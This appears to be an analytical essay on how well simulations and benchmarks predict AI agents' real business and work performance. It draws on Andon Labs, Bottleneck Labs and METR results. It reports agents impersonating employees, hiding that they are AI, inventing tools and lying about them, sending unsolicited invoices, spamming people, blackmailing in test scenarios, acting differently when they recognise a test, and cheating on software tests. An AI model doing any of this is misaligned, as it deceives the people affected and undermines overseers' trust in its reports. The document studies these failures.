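Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona negotiated with suppliers and hired two baristas, who make and serve the coffee. Backlund told Observer that the café took in 10,000 kronor (about $1,068) in its first week. After two weeks the total was 44,000 kronor (about $4,659), according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

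How much the café has lost depends on which spending counts as a loss. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported sales of more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. So the café had spent at least $16,000 on top of what it earned. Much of this went on one-time setup costs. Some of it may be recoverable, because one of Mona's first tasks was to arrange a $13,000 deposit, which may have come out of the budget.

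In a 2026 conference talk, Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, gave a much smaller figure, saying that Gemini had lost "6K" in a few months. He didn't name the currency. His chart of the café's profit leaves out fixed costs, and the figure probably does too. Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 about a month before the talk. Petersson thought GPT-5.5 seemed to be doing better, though the cumulative result was still negative.

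Running on Gemini, the agent made many ordering mistakes. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The agent also wrote to city officials in the names of two Andon Labs employees.

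### The radio stations

Andon Labs gave four agents, running on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, an internet radio station each. Each agent started with $20 and had to buy music, plan and present programmes, and turn a profit. According to Barrett Media (2026), the four stations together earned only a few hundred dollars in the first six months or so, and the one real sponsorship deal was worth $45.

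Andon Labs publicised the stations in May 2026, and thousands of listeners arrived. By 7 July, less than eight weeks after the public launch, Claude's station had brought in $2,662 in revenue, Gemini's $1,948, GPT's $586 and Grok's $505. These figures are second-hand, from a summary of an Andon Labs update that Shimabukuro (2026) wrote with ChatGPT's help. Petersson said that the agents spent money as soon as they received it, mostly on new songs, and rarely invested for the long term.

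If "a few hundred" dollars means less than $570, the total of about $5,700 is more than ten times what the stations earned in their first six months. Publicity is the obvious explanation for the increase. Anyone who compared the two periods without knowing about the launch might have concluded that the agents had become far better at business.

### Bottleneck Labs' short trials

Bottleneck Labs, which isn't connected with Andon Labs' projects, has published two much shorter trials. Both trials are small and self-reported, and their headline losses include more than the money the agents spent.

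In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and the app earned no new revenue. The agent's balance fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which matches the price of a campaign in which it hired 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app. The title gives the loss as $447. The other $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model, since the group counted that cost as a loss in a later trial.

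In the later trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their combined bank balance fell by about $360, from $2,100 to $1,740.20. The stated loss of nearly $3,200 also includes about $2,800 in fees for the models. The agents earned no revenue, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself.

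The loss understates the damage the agents could have done. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' e-mail addresses from a public forum and e-mailed them so often that one complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. Other agents did very little. One, running on Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours.

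### Simulated scores beside real results

The table uses Vending-Bench 2 averages from late September 2026. Any model outside the top ten either averaged $7,343 or less or was not tested by Andon Labs.

| Business and period | Model | Human help | Vending-Bench 2 | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one: about a month in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocking; people played the wholesaler | Not in the top ten | Lost money |
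| Project Vend, phase two: several months in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Approving purchases, restocking, rescuing bad deals | Not in the top ten | Weeks with a loss became rare |
| *Wall Street Journal* machine | Setups from both phases | Much as in Project Vend | Not in the top ten | Gave away its stock and went bankrupt |
| Seven office machines: to August 2025 | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | Regular intervention | No single score | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
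| San Francisco store: from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | Two workers, advice from a board | Not in the top ten | Estimated loss of $6,300–8,300 a month |
| Stockholm café: a few months from April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two baristas | Not in the top ten | Lost "6K", probably before fixed costs |
| Stockholm café: the next month | GPT-5.5 | Baristas | $7,524 | Seemed better; cumulative result still negative |
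| Four radio stations: 14 May to 7 July 2026 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Publicity from Andon Labs | Depends on the version | Revenue of $2,662, $1,948, $586 and $505 |
| iPhone app: 24 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol | Setup only | $9,619 | No revenue, $99.50 spent |
| Seven new businesses: 72 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol and six others | Setup; two agents halted | $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No revenue, about $360 spent |

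These results don't allow a meaningful correlation. The table has a score in dollars for only two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and any two points give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. In the trial with seven models, all seven earned nothing, so there is no ranking by real revenue to compare with their simulation scores.

More scores wouldn't solve the problem, since the real businesses differ from the simulation in almost every way that could affect profit, including the task. The simulated agent sells ordinary products from one machine to customers whose purchases follow a formula. The agents in offices took special orders over Slack, the café's agent dealt with permits and staff, and the radio agents sold advertising and looked for an audience. Most of Bottleneck Labs' agents had to invent a business before they could sell anything.

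Rent is also higher for the San Francisco store, at about $250 a day compared with $2 a day for a simulated vending machine's location. GPT-6 Astra's average profit in Vending-Bench 2 was about $15,000, which would cover the store's rent for about two months.

The scaffolds also differ. One agent runs the business in Vending-Bench 2, but phase two of Project Vend divided the work among three agents, and several agents run the San Francisco store. The real agents also had tools that the simulation doesn't offer, such as customer records and phone calls to applicants. Since changing the scaffold alone can change how models rank on a test, a score from one setup is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a business that uses another.

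The real trials lasted from 24 hours to several months, while the simulations cover a year. Short trials can make an agent look worse, because a business that spends heavily on setup will probably show a loss in its first months even if the manager is good, and three days is hardly any time to find customers. Human support makes the real results look better. People often stepped in when an agent running a real business made a ruinous deal, which nobody does in the simulations, so the real results reflect the work of both the agent and its helpers.

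The radio stations come closest to a fair comparison of models, because all four agents ran for the same period with the same budget and similar tools. Gemini's station earned more than three times as much as GPT's, yet no Gemini model is in the Vending-Bench 2 top ten, which includes several GPT models. This is only weak evidence that success with a vending machine doesn't carry over to radio, because each model had one station and the result depended on what listeners happened to like. Even a perfect match between the stations' ranking and the simulation's would occur by chance one time in 24.

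### Did better models cause the improvements?

Project Vend lost money with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and made money with later models. The better models may have contributed, but Anthropic also changed the tools, the prompts, the procedures and the number of agents. It counts the new procedures among the most effective changes. Some of the merchandise became more profitable because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on metal cubes itself.

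The customers also behaved differently, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts after months of doing so. An agent that gives in to one request in ten will lose less money when it gets fewer requests, even if it is no better at refusing. The newsroom test is useful here because the reporters had not grown tired of asking, and they got the stock for free.

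Andon Labs' August report is further evidence that the newer model doesn't explain all of the improvement. The agent that sold store credit at a fiftieth of its value was running on Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the one that lost money in phase one, so moving to that model wasn't enough to prevent absurd deals. The upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have caused the improvement, but Anthropic kept changing the setup and notes that there is no clean break between the phases. A company that upgraded only the model in its own shop couldn't expect the same result. To measure how much the model contributed, Anthropic would have had to run the old and new models at the same time, in the same scaffold and with comparable customers.

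When GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro at the café, the results seemed to improve, but Petersson himself said that the environment was too messy to tell which model was better. Keeping the same premises made the change look more like an experiment, but Gemini had managed the café while newspapers were writing about it.

It isn't clear which model the publicity helped. It brought in customers and unusual deals. One man paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the first two weeks' sales include both deals, the deals account for more than a quarter of the total, which would have made Gemini look good. But publicity can also attract people who want to trick the agent. Gemini also had to find suppliers and learn what sold, while GPT-5.5 took over a café that was already running.

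Sales also varied greatly while the model stayed the same. If the reported totals are right, the café took in 10,000 kronor in its first week and 34,000 in its second, both under Gemini. A better month after a change of model is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused the improvement.

The two models seem to have behaved differently. Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. GPT-5.5 also refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers, which might have been a good deal. If GPT-5.5 is the better manager, Vending-Bench 2 ranked the two correctly, assuming Andon Labs tested Gemini 3.1 Pro there, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

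### What did the simulation anticipate?

On a favourable reading, Vending-Bench predicted the direction of progress. In early 2025, agents often collapsed in the simulation, and Anthropic's shop lost money. Later models earned much more in the simulation, and the real machines began to make a profit. Petersson said the machines didn't really work at first and worked fairly well about six months later. Running them then became too easy, he said, so the company moved on to a café.

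This is weak evidence that the simulation predicts real performance, though. Models were improving at many things during the same period, so almost any test with rising scores would have predicted that they would get better at running vending machines. The simulation also poorly predicted whether a shop would make money, which is the more practical question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit on average in the original Vending-Bench, but a newer model lost money in Anthropic's office.

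The simulation was more useful for predicting particular failures. In Vending-Bench, agents lost track of deliveries and stock. The café's agent later missed supplier deadlines and placed duplicate orders, and Luna forgot its own policy. Some simulated agents also reacted wildly to ordinary problems, like the one that e-mailed the FBI about a $2 fee. In Anthropic's shop, the agent claimed to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many e-mails to the company's security staff. When Andon Labs was slow to handle refunds at another machine, the agent acting as chief executive called the delay a nuclear apocalypse in its reasoning and created many useless notes and tasks.

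Part of this agreement exists because Andon Labs copied some of the problems in Vending-Bench 2 from its real machines. Those problems don't count as predictions about the machines, though they might count as predictions about businesses that opened later.

The less favourable reading is that an agent can earn a high score in a simulation where customers hardly ever ask for favours and still be too eager to please real ones. In the real offices, the people who tried to cheat the agents were mostly customers, rather than suppliers as in Vending-Bench 2, and on most days Andon Labs saw several attempts at every location. These attempts worked because the agents were eager to please. They gave discounts after Andon Labs had told them not to, and let customers change the terms of a sale afterwards. Anthropic and Andon Labs both suspect that this weakness comes from training models to be helpful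 assistants.

The real tests may exaggerate the problem, because employees of AI companies enjoy tricking an agent. Andon Labs acknowledges that relying on them sacrifices some realism. An ordinary shop would probably face fewer attempts, but it would still face some. The café, whose agent agreed to the 99% discount, is open to the public. One listener paid Grok's radio station a dollar, and the agent treated this as a major sponsorship and mentioned the listener 131 times.

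The kind of lying also differed. Simulated agents lied to suppliers to save money. In the office machines, nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found involved inventing something to satisfy a customer. For example, an agent on GPT-5 made up a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and kept defending the story when an employee challenged it. The businesses of 2026 look more like the simulation in this respect. Mona posed as an employee because it expected officials to give a human priority, and Luna sometimes didn't tell applicants that it was an AI, reasoning that the disclosure would put off good candidates.

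For anyone hoping to make money, the largest difference between simulated and real businesses may be demand. Vending-Bench supplies customers every day, and they buy if the product and price are right. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial attracted 11 real visitors between them, and none became a user. GPT-5.5 misjudged demand at the café. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours, it looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because it had never sold anything outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time. An agent that runs a simulated vending machine doesn't choose opening hours, so its score can't show whether it would make this mistake.

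## Why does an agent behave differently in a simulation and in use?

An agent can do well in a simulation and badly in a real business even though its abilities are the same in both. The simulated people may be easier to deal with than real ones, or the simulation may leave out something that matters in the real business. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. The evidence is best for the effect of simulated people, because an experimenter can replace a simulated customer with a real person and keep everything else the same.

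### Simulated customers and real people

Several of these experiments use τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, for example to return an air purifier. The agent can search and change a database. It passes if the database ends up in the expected state and the customer has received any information the task requires.

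In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave 451 people and 31 language models the briefs for 165 tasks and had them play the user. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

The transcripts suggest that an agent has an easier job with a simulated customer because it rarely has to ask for missing information or deal with irritation. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order the purifier belonged to. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. About 29% of people's messages had three words or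 fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

The size of the error depends on which model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for the newer GPT-5.1, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in. Groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o was nearly as good a substitute for one group as another group would have been.

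However, "success" here means only that the conversation passed the benchmark's automatic check. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate exactly and still poorly predict whether customers got what they wanted.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with a simulated customer underestimated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The researchers ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o as the agent and a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. When participants in the United States took the customer's place, the agent succeeded 30.8% of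 the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated rate of 60%.

Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 25% on a task will fail it five times in a row about 24% of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain by chance. The agent averaged about 68% across all the shop tasks in simulation, so if chance had distorted the 60% figure, a second round of simulation would more likely have raised it than lowered it.

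Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The simulated success rates average 50% by design, and the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English. But when compared at each difficulty level, the simulated and real rates differed by an average of 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the average difference was 20.3 points. A company that checked only the overall average could conclude that its simulator was accurate when it was badly wrong for some customers.

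The agent also failed for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but in 24.5% of those with people, where the user was more often the source of the problem. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and do too little about unclear or incomplete requests.

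### Customers who lose interest

In both studies, participants acted out a goal that somebody else had given them. A person paid to return an air purifier won't decide it isn't worth the trouble, but a real customer might. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied this using 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of those conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

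Chen gave a model a real conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified this message and the customer's real one. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated and real messages showed almost the same level of interest. For customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated messages were also nearly twice as likely to show the customer considering the purchase. At points where real customers said "not now" and stopped replying, simulated ones tended to ask about the price.

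After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A pushy sales agent would therefore look more effective in the simulation than it is, because it would seem to be making progress with people who in real use would be about to leave. The results come from one service and depend on how a model classified each message, although Chen found the same pattern with a classifier from another model family.

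Telling the simulator to be more difficult has had mixed results. When Chen told it that it could be bored or impatient, the average error fell to about a fifth. But the simulator mostly became too reluctant when playing people who went on to buy, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed far more uncertainty than real people do. The average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

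Training a model on real conversations may work better. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that simulators Naous and colleagues trained this way substantially lowered the apparent performance of AI assistants. But a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or imitate human behaviour, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. They think this happened because the models were bad at following their briefs.

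*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical situations, then tried to identify possible conditions and decide what care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked. When given the descriptions directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The researchers also tested the models with simulated patients, but those tests didn't predict these failures.

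The study covers short chatbot conversations about written scenarios, so its figures can't be applied to agents that work for months. But it shows that a model can have the right knowledge and do well with simulated users without being much help to real ones.

### What the designers left out

Replacing simulated customers with people corrects only one part of a simulation. The designers also decide what can happen in it, and an agent in use may face something they never thought of. Petersson gives an example of the unplanned requests that real users make: a listener asked the radio station run by Gemini to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and the agent played it. A simulated radio station could test for this only if its designers included such a request.

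Some simulations deliberately leave out parts of the real system. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, tests its customer-service agents. Software plays the customers and generates the replies that the agent gets when it tries to look up or change something. This protects real accounts but leaves the bank's own systems untested. For example, if a real system is slow to confirm that it has ordered a new card, the agent might try again and order a second one. The agent would never make this mistake in a test where the simulated system always replies at once.

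Designers can also get the rules or other details wrong, even in a very detailed simulator. *CARE* (2026), which describes another company's customer-service agents, calls its simulator "a modeled world, not a digital twin" and warns that its rules and simulated users may be wrong. The team had not yet measured how closely the simulator matched real use.

Making a simulation more realistic fixes only the omissions its designers know about. Andon Labs, for instance, added late deliveries and dishonest suppliers to Vending-Bench 2 based on its experience with real machines. Designers can't add problems that nobody has imagined or run into, and running the simulation doesn't reveal how many of these are missing.

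Running a simulation more times doesn't reveal failures in situations it leaves out. Suppose a company's agents will cause ten serious failures a year, six in situations that its simulation includes and four in situations that it doesn't. Even if the simulation reproduces those six failures perfectly, running it a thousand more times would only make the estimate of six more precise, and the company would still underestimate the total by 40%.

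Designers can try to include surprises. Akkil and colleagues describe how Emergence World, their simulated town, can stage phishing attacks, sudden shortages and infrastructure failures. The agents can't anticipate these events, but the designers still chose them. The town also receives live news and weather, which can bring in events that nobody planned. This is an improvement, but it only covers surprises that arrive as news or weather, and a new kind of fraud aimed at the agents themselves probably wouldn't arrive that way.

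Fraud is especially hard to simulate because real fraudsters adapt. A test with a fixed set of scams measures only how well the agent resists those scams. If the agent refuses all ten scams in a test, a real fraudster can try an eleventh and change it until it works. Customers in the real shops did something similar when they kept asking for discounts until the agent gave in.

A test can also leave out other agents that the agent would meet in use. In Emergence World, the same models behaved differently in a town with a mix of models than in one where every agent used the same model, though there was only one town of each kind. An agent that negotiates honestly with simulated suppliers might act differently once real suppliers use their own agents.

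A company can get a rough idea of what its simulation lacks by running a small pilot and checking whether each failure could have happened in the simulation. If most couldn't have, a good score in the simulation is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in use. A short pilot will probably miss the rarest failures too, but the simulation's designers don't choose what happens in the pilot.

### When the agent recognises a test

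Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In Vending-Bench, a customer asked Claude Fable for a refund on a defective item. According to Petersson, the model considered withholding the refund because the customer was simulated and so couldn't be harmed. We can't tell from this one case whether the model would have treated a real customer better. If it would have refunded a real customer without hesitation, the test makes it look less honest than it would be in use. But its reasoning could also have been an excuse to keep the money, and it might have found a different excuse with a real customer.

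Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better than it is. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

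Believing the situation was real may not account for all of the roughly eightfold difference in blackmail rates, because Anthropic didn't randomly assign the runs to the two groups. The grouping depended on what the model wrote about whether the situation was real, so the runs may also have differed in other ways. For example, more careful reasoning in some runs might have made the model more likely both to identify the story as contrived and to reject blackmail.

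A difference between careful and hasty runs could produce a similar split even if the model's belief had no effect. Suppose that in 100 careful runs, the model says "test" 90 times and "real" 10 times, and blackmails someone 5% of the time whichever it says. In 100 hasty runs, it says "test" 10 times and "real" 90 times, and blackmails someone 60% of the time whichever it says.

| What the model says | Careful runs | Hasty runs | Expected blackmail |
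|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" | 10 | 90 | 0.5 + 54 = 54.5% |
| "Test" | 90 | 10 | 4.5 + 6 = 10.5% |

These numbers are invented, and the real split may well be partly due to belief. The model's statements also may not reflect its beliefs. To measure the effect of belief, researchers have to change the model's belief themselves and keep everything else as similar as possible.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) altered the reasoning that models write before they act, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The models became less likely to act covertly when they were made aware of being in a test, and more likely to when they were made unaware of it. This is better evidence than Anthropic's split because the researchers controlled what changed, although altering a model's reasoning could also affect its behaviour in other ways.

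Another method changes the model's internal activity. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in use. They then added a pattern to its internal activity that suppressed its awareness of being tested. The model then wrote code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Because the researchers had trained the difference into the model, they knew how it should behave in deployment and could check that the method worked. However, type hints are harmless, and a habit that researchers train into a model may be easier to switch off than one it acquires in ordinary training.

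Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, according to the model's 2025 system card. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. These experiments are good evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's conduct, but they don't show how much it changes the results of a year-long business simulation.

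The blackmail and refund cases also suggest that awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. A model may behave better if it suspects that its ethics are being tested, but it may see no harm in cheating customers if it thinks they are only part of a business game. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every model's rate of misconduct. It would be better to suppress awareness in a random half of Vending-Bench runs and compare refunds, lies and final balances between the two halves. Starting a simulation from a real agent's history may also help, as Petersson reports fewer signs of awareness in such runs, especially in the first few turns.

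### Can a flawed simulation still rank models correctly?

A simulation that is too easy can still help a company choose between two agents, as long as it overstates their success rates by similar amounts. If it raises both rates by 14 points, the better agent still comes first.

Suppose agent A's real success rate is *r*<sub>A</sub> and the simulation overstates it by *e*<sub>A</sub>, and likewise for agent B. If A is really better, the simulation ranks them correctly when

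*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> > *e*<sub>B</sub> − *e*<sub>A</sub>

Suppose agent A succeeds with 70% of real customers and agent B with 62%. If the simulation adds 14 points to both, A still leads by 8 points. If it adds 5 points to A and 15 to B, B scores higher, at 77% to A's 75%. This could easily happen if A is good at asking for missing information and B isn't, because simulated customers who volunteer everything would help B more. It could also happen if B's developer trained it on the same simulator, or if only one agent recognised the test.

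The experiments that replaced simulated customers with people each tested only one agent with them, so they can't show whether agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for nine agents. The researchers used six simulators to replay 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like websites and games. The reference ranking came from real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

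The best simulator put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the same order as the reference, a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.67. The simulator with the highest overall score for resembling real users got only 26 pairs right, so a more realistic simulated user is not always better for ranking agents. The same model classified the reactions of real and simulated users, so a shared bias in its judgements could have made the rankings agree more than they should.

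One pair of replays shows how a simulator can hide a difference between agents. A user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent supplied image files for the logo and banner, while the other only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so a ranking based on such reactions would rate the two agents equally.

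Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also told simulated users to favour one agent by excusing its mistakes. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing sets of checks on simulator quality failed to detect the bias. A simulator can therefore pass ordinary tests of realism while giving one agent an unfair advantage.

Results from Nubank are more encouraging. Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real results for four versions of an agent that the bank had already deployed. The simulation put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order and correctly identified the best and worst, even though its simulated customers were far too talkative. Only 22.4% of them used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89.0% of real customers. A simpler simulator, which just asked a language model to play the customer, ranked the best version last.

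With four versions, a random ranking would get at least five pairs right one time in six, so this is modest evidence. The comparison used a model's scores for the conversations, not profit or customer satisfaction, and two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. Nubank also tried two agents in live experiments after developing or selecting them with the simulation. They increased the share of customers who got what they needed without asking for a person by 4.9 and 8.8 percentage points. Those experiments show that the simulation can find good candidates, but not how many good ones it rejected.

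A simulated ranking is most trustworthy when the agents are similar, such as successive versions of one agent in the same scaffold, and their scores are far apart. The simulation should also have ranked earlier agents correctly for the same kind of work and customers. Rankings of models from different developers need more checking because the models may differ in their training and in how readily they recognise a test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

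## Do tests built from long work tasks predict usefulness at work?

Many tests give an agent a task whose result can be checked by software, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a program. These tests usually don't need simulated customers or suppliers, so they avoid some of the problems of simulated businesses. But an employer still has to decide what a good score means for its own work.

Usefulness at work could mean that the agent can finish a task, that people will accept its output, or that the organisation will produce more. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a payments program. It has finished the task if the program now passes its tests. The team has accepted the output if it adds the fix to the product. The organisation produces more only if it ships more or better software over the year for the same money. If the code passes the tests but nobody else can understand it, the team will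 reject it. The team can also accept every fix and still produce no more than before, if checking the fixes takes as long as writing them would have.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the best-known measure of whether agents can finish tasks, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

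METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. The agent then attempts each task six times.

Next, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. A simple curve of this kind is

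P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance. If *H* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the 80% time horizon is two hours. If *k* is 0.5, it is only 30 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% time horizon can therefore differ a lot in how long a task an employer could give them with reasonable confidence.

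Real models also have a large gap between their 50% and 80% time horizons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% time horizon at four hours. An employer that wants 99% reliability would have to give the agent much shorter tasks. On the curve with *k* = 1 and a 50% time horizon of eight hours, the agent reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

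An agent may always complete some tasks and always fail others, even when they are all about as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that needs the same kind of task done every day might therefore find the agent almost perfect or useless, and couldn't predict which from the time horizon alone.

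The human times also need careful interpretation because METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's daily work.

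### One model, three time horizons

The estimate can also depend heavily on how testers treat cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In other tasks, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

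Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on four, solves three without cheating and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheated attempts count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The table shows this invented example alongside METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
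|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, 71 hours is nearly nine days, and 270 hours is almost seven weeks. All three figures come from the same runs, so a manager could draw very different conclusions depending on which one they saw.

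Counting cheating as failure seems right for an employer, because a program that passes only by exploiting the test won't work in use. But it may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR tried to avoid this problem by leaving out the runs with cheating, but then it had no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an employer with different instructions could see more or less cheating.

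Even without cheating, the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer estimates, based on an updated set of tests with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

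### Would anyone accept the work?

A time horizon based on automatic checks measures only whether an agent can finish a task. In other work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

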